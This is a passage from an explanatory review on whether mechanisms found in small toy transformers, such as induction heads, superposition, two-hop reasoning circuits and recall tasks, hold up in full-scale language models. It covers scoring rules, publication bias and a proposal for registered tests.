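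To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first identified the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. At earlier checkpoints, they then measured each of its three stages by dividing the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence that stage. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. The ratios were also high in the larger models, though the 160-million-parameter model's circuit differed from the others in lacking a type of head that detects repeated names.

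These scores are good evidence that the algorithm stayed the same when the heads implementing it changed. But they cover only one task, and with a score of 50%, other heads could contribute as much as the expected ones. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which small models cannot solve, may well allow a wider range of algorithms.

The training steps at which heads appear may also be misleading. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B ranks "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the finished model's unembedding to the same internal state, "are" ranked higher. The state already favoured the right answer, but the model had not yet learned to convert it into output. They warn that head scores calculated through the unembedding, as in Tigges and colleagues' study, have the same ambiguity. In small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding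 learned, faster learning closed the gap between state and output sooner and hardly affected the final loss. A toy model and a language model could therefore seem to acquire a mechanism at different times only because their unembeddings learn at different speeds.

### Small networks need more tuning

A small network can also differ from a large one because nobody has tuned it well enough. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied this using scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

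L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b,

where p is the number of parameters, d is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Earlier researchers had found such laws unreliable in models below about 100 million parameters.

Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters with random combinations of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay. With four combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit one. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise. With 256, it was accurate and also predicted the loss of larger models, up to 268 million parameters.

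Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such combination is

1 − (1 − 0.079)⁴ ≈ 28% at 4 million parameters,

1 − (1 − 0.281)⁴ ≈ 73% at 134 million.

The smaller model needs about 16 tries to reach 73%. A researcher who gives models of every size four tries will tend to compare a badly tuned small model with a well-tuned large one, and may mistake the difference for an effect of size.

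Distant extrapolation remains risky even with more tuning. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the tested sizes but diverged far beyond them, mainly because the estimates of E varied so much. When Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, the now-standard one did better at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves predicted that it would remain better at larger sizes if both designs shared the same E, but that the older design would eventually overtake it if each had its own.

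These results all concern loss, but the researchers also tested benchmark accuracy. They found that models with the same loss had similar abilities if they had trained on the same data, but they did not examine mechanisms. Models can perform equally well using different algorithms, as the Clock and the Pizza show. The researchers' smallest model has two layers with one head each, which is just enough for an induction head, but it trained on only about 130 million tokens, and we don't know whether it formed one.

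The study makes some negative results less convincing. If a mechanism fails to appear in a small network after four attempts, the settings may be the cause. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied one condition at a time on natural text and found no induction heads when the model could read at most 16 tokens, or when only 30% of the text samples contained a repeated pair of tokens. Tuning for loss alone is not enough either, since settings such as weight decay can change how a network stores its features. It is safer to examine several networks with different settings and nearly the best loss, and to report whether they share the mechanism.

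### A plan with five changes

Suppose a two-layer attention-only transformer with ten heads per layer learns to copy repeated pairs of tokens from synthetic sequences. Ablating the top 10% of its heads by induction score removes 90% of its advantage on repeated random tokens. The same ablation in Pythia-410M removes only 30%. These numbers are invented. The researcher wants to know which difference between the two models explains the gap.

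The easiest first step is to repeat the ablation in Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M, which requires no training. If the effect is already weak in these small models, large size cannot be the cause. The researcher then retrains the toy from five seeds. If the results range from 85% to 95%, it would be reasonable to decide in advance that only a figure below 70% counts as a change. Each row below starts again from the original toy, with fresh tuning.

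| Change | If the figure stays near 90% | If it falls below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Train on ordinary text | Real text alone does not explain the gap. | Text may teach another way of copying. Try TinyStories to see whether simple text is enough. |
| Add MLPs | The network still copies mainly through these heads. | MLPs may share the work or compensate. Ablate them along with the heads. |
| Use six layers | Depth alone does not supply a substitute. | Later heads may take over. Ablate the next-strongest heads too. |
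| Use 30 heads per layer | A larger number of heads alone does not spread the work. | The work may be spread more widely. Ablate larger shares until the ability disappears. |
| Train ten times as long | The heads keep their role. | The heads may change role late in training. Find out when, and which components replace them. |

The deeper network and the one with more heads per layer both have 60 heads, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads. But adding heads to a layer also makes either each head narrower or the layer wider, so the researcher should try both.

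The figure can fall even if the mechanism hasn't changed. If ablating 20% of the heads in the six-layer network brings the figure back to 90%, the network probably has spare copies of the same mechanism, and the toy model correctly captures how copying works but not how many heads do it. If removing every induction head leaves half the ability intact, the network has another way to copy that the toy model lacks.

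If no single change lowers the figure, it may take two or more together. Testing every combination of five changes means training 32 networks, or 160 with five seeds each, before any tuning. That is practical for very small networks, since the 4-million-parameter networks in Lourie and colleagues' study trained in under an hour on one graphics processor. The alternative is to start from the smallest Pythia model that shows the gap and simplify it one property at a time.

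Researchers sometimes have to stop before reaching the larger model because only a company could retrain or inspect it. They should then name the largest system in which the mechanism held and the properties that remain untested. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, ask the same of any theory of training, and expect a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted ones. Liu suggests that companies unwilling to release a model could at least publish the phenomena they observe in it, but researchers would first have to use small models to work out what the companies should measure.

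## How often toy-model mechanisms held up, and what predicted it

The six topics covered so far produced eight claims about language models, because induction heads and in-context learning gave two each. Researchers have tested all eight in full-scale models, though some much more thoroughly than others, so we can roughly count how many held up.

### Scoring rules and results

A component counts as found if researchers identified it, or the pattern that defines the phenomenon, in a full-scale model using a test that could have come out negative. The score is "partly" if the method assumed what it was looking for, or if researchers found only something analogous. A causal role counts as shown if an intervention, such as an ablation, had the effect that the toy model implies. The score is "partly" if the interventions covered only part of the mechanism.

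These are scored separately because observing a component supports only a claim of association, while a claim about its effect needs an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues draw this distinction in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

A quantity matches if the value derived from the toy model is within 10% of the measured value, and partly matches if only the shape of a curve agrees. A claim that nobody has checked is scored separately as "untested" rather than as a failure.

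| Claim | Component found | Causal role | Quantity | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads improve the prediction of late tokens | yes | yes | untested | On a detail: GPT-2 appears to have a second version of the circuit |
| Induction heads drive few-shot learning | yes | no | untested | On the main claim: function vector heads matter more |
| Networks store more features than they have dimensions | partly | partly | yes | On a detail: related features cluster instead of spreading apart |
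| In-context learning is gradient descent | no | untested | no | On the main claim, in its strict form: the order of examples affects LLaMA's answers |
| In-context learning fades with long training | no | untested | untested | On the main claim, so far: few-shot accuracy kept improving in Pythia |
| Language models generalise long after memorising | partly | untested | untested | On a detail: accuracy does not jump all at once |
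| Networks add numbers as angles | yes | partly | untested | On a detail: Llama 3.1 8B fits the Clock less well |
| Attention sinks switch heads off | yes | yes | partly | On a detail: training only on late positions nearly removes sinks |

Researchers found the component in four of the eight cases, partly found it in two and did not find it in two. Two of the four successes concern the same induction heads, so the count is three of seven if each component counts once. Causal tests of five claims confirmed two, partly confirmed two and went against one. Only three claims had a quantitative test, with one match, one partial match and one mismatch. Contrary evidence affects the main claim in three cases and a detail in the other five.

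Two of the eight claims, those about late tokens and attention sinks, have a clear "yes" for both the component and its causal role. If "partly" also counts, superposition and addition by angles bring the total to four. The scores depend on judgement. For example, a stricter rule would have made the superposition exponent (0.91, against a predicted 1) only a partial match.

These eight claims come from well-known work, not from a systematic survey. A systematic survey would decide in advance which toy models to include and follow up every one, including those nobody cites. Sharkey and colleagues list nine earlier reviews of interpretability and related topics, but a review gives a success rate only if it selects its cases this way.

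### Why published cases overstate success

A toy model that leads nowhere is hard to publish. In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Diaz-Rodriguez argues that the field's focus on benchmark scores leaves negative results underreported. The effect on a tally can be large. Suppose that 30 of 100 toy-model mechanisms carry over to language models, and that researchers publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Readers then see 24 successes and 14 failures, an apparent success rate of 63% when the true rate is 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

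Researchers also search larger models specifically for the patterns they saw in the toy model. If a language model has 1,000 attention heads and 1% of them resemble the toy's pattern by chance, a search will turn up ten convincing examples. This doubt applies to both the dormant head in Llama 2 7B and the feature dictionaries from Claude 3 Sonnet. Joshi and colleagues point out that automatic scoring of feature descriptions can rate even random structure highly, so a search needs a comparison with heads or features chosen at random.

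There is also a bias in the other direction. Refuting a famous claim is worth a paper, which is partly why the claims about few-shot learning and gradient descent were tested so carefully. A less famous claim with the same faults might still stand because nobody has tried to refute it. We have no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Six candidate criteria

The eight cases suggest six properties that might distinguish toy models whose mechanisms held up from those whose mechanisms didn't. Each property has at least one case in its favour and one against.

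| Criterion | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards the mechanism in both systems | Text rewards copying, which carried over. It seldom rewards estimating 20 unknown weights, and gradient descent in context did not carry over. | Text rewards induction heads too, but few-shot accuracy depends mostly on other heads. |
| The toy's data has the statistics that the mechanism uses | Word correlations from real text reproduced the circle of months, which independent features had not. | Independent features still gave nearly the right exponent for the loss. |
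| Nothing left out of the toy offered an easier route | The two-layer models had no function vector heads. The regression networks had no familiar tasks to recognise. | The toy adders had no decimal digits or remembered sums to rely on, but the circles still appeared in language models. |
| The result survives changes of seed and design | In toy adders, the circles survived a change of attention but the Clock did not. In GPT-J, only the circles have good support. | Induction heads dominated in all the small attention-only models, but this did not make them the main cause of few-shot learning. |
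| The metric is the same in both systems | The case for induction heads holds on the token-loss difference and fails on few-shot accuracy. | The superposition exponent carried over from reconstruction error to next-token loss. |
| Researchers derived a prediction that they had not used to build the toy | The equal attention scores for sinks and the exponent for superposition were both new predictions. | Copying carried over without one. "Ungrokking" was a successful new prediction in toy networks, but strict grokking has not appeared in pretraining. |

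The best predictor of whether a mechanism held up was whether it survived changes of seed and design in the toy model. Grokking, the fading of in-context learning and the one-step form of gradient descent all depended on particular settings, and none of them has clearly appeared in a language model. Copying, basic superposition and sinks were more robust, and they held up in language models. If the circles represent addition, the criterion fits seven of eight cases, with few-shot learning as the exception. The criterion is also plausible because moving to a language model changes the design much more than anything a researcher is likely to try in the toy.

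The criterion about easier routes explains the failures well but is hard to use in advance. In 2022, nobody could have listed function vector heads as missing from a two-layer model, because nobody had described them yet. A researcher can only list broad omissions, such as depth or stored knowledge, and test those.

Using the same metric and making a new prediction make it easier to tell whether a mechanism has carried over, but they don't cause it to carry over. Similarly, Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to make falsifiable quantitative predictions because a theory that only accounts for known results is hard to refute.

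### Two-hop factual reasoning

Testing the criteria requires cases that were not used to form them. One such case involves questions that require two facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in which year?" A model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can answer by first identifying Michelle, the "bridge" between the two facts, without writing her name.

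Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 relations to others, which gives 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all of these and some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9.2% of unseen two-hop questions correctly. It took about 50 times as many steps to answer them almost perfectly.

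Wang and colleagues used activation patching to trace a two-part circuit. The lower layers find the bridge entity and store it at layer 5, and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. The bridge entity was readable at layer 5 throughout grokking, but its influence on the answer was weak at first and then grew. The second hop therefore formed later than the first.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by circuit efficiency. In the main run, the training data contained 7.2 two-hop facts for every single fact in the 95% of the world that it combined. Memorising everything means storing

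40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600 facts.

The two-stage circuit needs one copy of the single facts in the lower layers and at most another in the upper layers, so it stores at most 80,000 facts in total. Raising the ratio of two-hop to single facts increases the storage needed for memorising and speeds up the switch. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at a fixed ratio did not speed up the switch.

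The second copy also explains why, even after 2 million steps, the network never learned to combine the 5% of single facts that the researchers kept out of all two-hop training examples. Training did not require it to store these facts in the upper layers, where the second hop takes place.

Later work on small networks gives more support to the circuit than to its link with grokking. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a transition between the hops at layer 5 of its trained model. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which used a transformer that shares weights between layers, found that on familiar kinds of data, networks that had not grokked followed the same path as those that had. It concludes that grokking and the circuit can each occur without the other.

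By the six criteria, this toy model should carry over poorly. Ordinary text probably combines most pairs of facts rarely or never, so training on it rewards a two-stage circuit much less than training on the toy data, which has seven combinations per fact. A model trained on ordinary text can also learn some answers without combining facts, because a text about Barack Obama may directly mention 1964, the year his wife was born. The link with grokking disappeared when the design changed. The metric does carry over, since accuracy on two-hop questions means much the same in both systems.

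The evidence from language models is mixed, but mostly fits this forecast. For questions the model answered correctly, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which each entity could be read from the model's internal states. At the last token of two-hop questions, GPT-J's bridge entity became readable at layer 7.8 on average and the answer at layer 8.4, the order that a two-stage circuit requires. With three hops, the answer became readable at layer 5.1, well before the two bridges at layers 9.9 and 10.8. With four hops, the order was completely reversed. An entity can be readable without the model using it, so the three- and four-hop results don't rule out a step-by-step circuit, but they are not what one would expect from it.

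*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) looked at questions that large models got right only after fine-tuning. In several models, success correlated with a higher probability of the answer given the first entity alone. A direct association between the first entity and the answer, such as Barack and 1964, would produce this correlation, but so could a two-stage circuit.

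A test with invented facts in the prompt removes such associations. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models three people's birth years, followed by three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Among models trained on a trillion tokens, those with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters stayed near that level. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. All the models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year directly. The toy network recalled its facts from its weights rather than reading them in the prompt, so the two tasks share only the hidden second step. Much larger models may well pass this test.

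The toy model's explanation of why two-hop reasoning fails has held up better than its explanation of how it succeeds. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis by Johnston and Belrose, who argue that hidden two-hop reasoning often forces a model to learn each fact twice. That agrees with the second copy of the facts in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Under the scoring rules above, the component is partly found, but its causal role in a full-scale model and any quantities are untested. The criteria predicted the outcome for the circuit reasonably well, but they do not distinguish between a mechanism and its limits, so they did not predict that the limits would carry over better.

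### Recall tasks for ranking architectures

In the other new case, researchers use a toy model to choose between designs. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have proposed replacements that need less, many of which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Training a large model for every proposal is too expensive, so they compare small networks on associative recall, in which a network sees a sequence such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" followed by "A" and must answer "4".

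In the usual version of the associative recall task, each sequence ended with one question, and there were fewer than 50 different tokens. Gated convolutions, which need less compute than attention, solved it perfectly. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) then trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that gated convolutions did worse than attention on real text, by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.

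To locate the gap, Arora and colleagues separated out tokens that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the text, leaving out pairs that were common in training. These made up 6.4% of all tokens. Their share of the gap is

0.064 × (gap in log perplexity on these tokens) / (gap in log perplexity on all tokens).

For H3, a gated convolution with 357 million parameters, the rounded figures give 0.064 × 0.88 / 0.09, or about 63%, close to the paper's 65.8%. The average over the models was 82%. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters did better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion.

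The old recall task did not reveal this weakness because, unlike real text, it did not require many recalls at varying distances from a large vocabulary. The new version asks several questions per sequence and uses a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Attention solved it with a width of 64 at every sequence length tested, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

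The researchers then tested the diagnosis on real text. To a convolutional model with about 360 million parameters, they added three attention layers that acted only on tokens that had already occurred in the text. This closed 85% of the gap on the recall tokens, while applying attention to random tokens did not help. The result is good causal evidence for the diagnosis, which predicted which tokens needed attention.

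In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Poli, Thomas and colleagues extended the idea to six small tasks: three kinds of recall, selective copying, compression and memorisation. They scored 21 architectures on these tasks and trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Better average scores correlated with lower perplexity for the same amount of computation. Hybrids of attention and other layers did best both on the small tasks and at scale, with up to 20% lower perplexity than the alternatives.

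The correlation between small-task scores and perplexity was strongest among successive versions of one design, Hyena, and noisier across different designs. The Hyena comparison is an easier test because there were only a handful of versions, and each added a change that had already improved the small-task scores. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, possibly because all the architectures scored about the same on it. The ranking of the language models also changed when text was split into single bytes instead of word pieces, so no fixed set of small-task scores could predict both rankings.

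Later results suggest that recall tasks predict recall much better than they predict general quality. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) compared hybrid models on recall from real documents. Recall had a correlation of 0.54 with language modelling, which means it accounts for about 29% of the variation in language modelling, and 0.70 with commonsense reasoning. Language modelling and commonsense reasoning had a correlation of 0.81 with each other. *MDN* (2026) still described the multi-question task as "highly predictive" of language modelling performance.

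Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models also differed far more in recall than in benchmark scores. One model with a fixed-size memory averaged 67.9 on 13 standard benchmarks, ahead of a transformer's 67.1. But when a prompt stated five people's birth years among 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the fixed-memory model retrieved the right year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the transformer. A recall task would therefore have been a good guide to which model was better at finding facts in a document, but a misleading guide to which scored higher on those benchmarks.

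Allen-Zhu also checked seven findings from Part 4.1 of the series and related work. Those studies had compared architectures on synthetic tasks, using networks with fewer than 100 million parameters. Six of the findings held in models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, although the evidence for one comes from runs that are not reported in the paper. The seventh was that transformers learn multi-step reasoning faster than architectures that use less compute. Allen-Zhu could not check it because nearly all the models did no better than guessing. This check is unusually complete, but it comes from the research programme that produced the findings.

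One of the six shows that too small a test can miss a real effect. Small networks had benefited from "Canon layers", which mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was smaller than the differences between seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens and better data, it appeared in every matched comparison of transformers. At 8 billion parameters, models with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same score on a test of knowledge. Larger tests could also change some of the "no" scores in the tally, especially the one for the fading of in-context learning.

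The criteria fit this case fairly well. The one-question task lacked the relevant statistics of text, and its ranking failed. The multi-question task had them and led to a successful new prediction about where to add attention. The metric mattered too, since the rankings held for recall but not for standard benchmarks. Shortcuts remain a danger even in the improved task. *HLA* (2026) found that models could exploit unintended shortcuts in a simple version of it, and that the data had to be much more varied.

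However, a task can rank two designs correctly even if they solve it with different mechanisms, so a good ranking doesn't show how either one works. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba, one of the designs that need less compute, comes close to transformers on a recall task but does the matching in its short convolutions, while a transformer uses attention.

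### Testing the criteria properly

Criteria drawn from eight cases may describe only those eight. Six yes-or-no criteria allow 64 different profiles, so it is easy to find some combination that separates four successes from four failures. Even a single criterion can look good by luck. If its ratings were coin flips, it would agree with at least seven of eight outcomes with probability 9/256, or 3.5%. With six such criteria, the chance that at least one does this well is

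1 − (1 − 0.035)⁶ ≈ 19%.

If someone had considered twenty ideas and kept the best six, the chance would be about 51%. The cases also overlap, since two concern induction heads and three concern in-context learning from examples. And anyone who rates a toy model as "robust" today already knows whether it succeeded, including in the two new cases.

A registered test would fix the ratings before anyone knew the outcomes. The organisers could take every paper from certain conferences in a given year that proposes a mechanism in a toy model and suggests that language models share it, excluding any that others have already tested. Two raters would independently score each paper on the six criteria, then publish their scores and how often they disagreed. For each paper, the organisers would register the full-scale model, the metric, the ablation and the result that counts as success. They would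 also register a control that should have no effect if the proposed mechanism is correct, as Diaz-Rodriguez recommends. A separate team would run the tests and publish all the results.

The number of papers matters more than the detail of the ratings. Suppose that 70% of the toy models that meet a criterion hold up, compared with 30% of the rest. With four papers in each group, the difference of 40 percentage points has a standard error of

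√(0.7 × 0.3/4 + 0.3 × 0.7/4) ≈ 0.32,

so the result could easily be zero. With 20 in each group the standard error falls to about 0.14, which is small enough to detect a difference of that size. Forty tests in models of several billion parameters would be a lot of work, but most would need only ablations on existing open models and no new training. The organisers should also ask experienced researchers to predict each outcome without using the criteria. If those guesses are just as accurate, the criteria add nothing to ordinary judgement.
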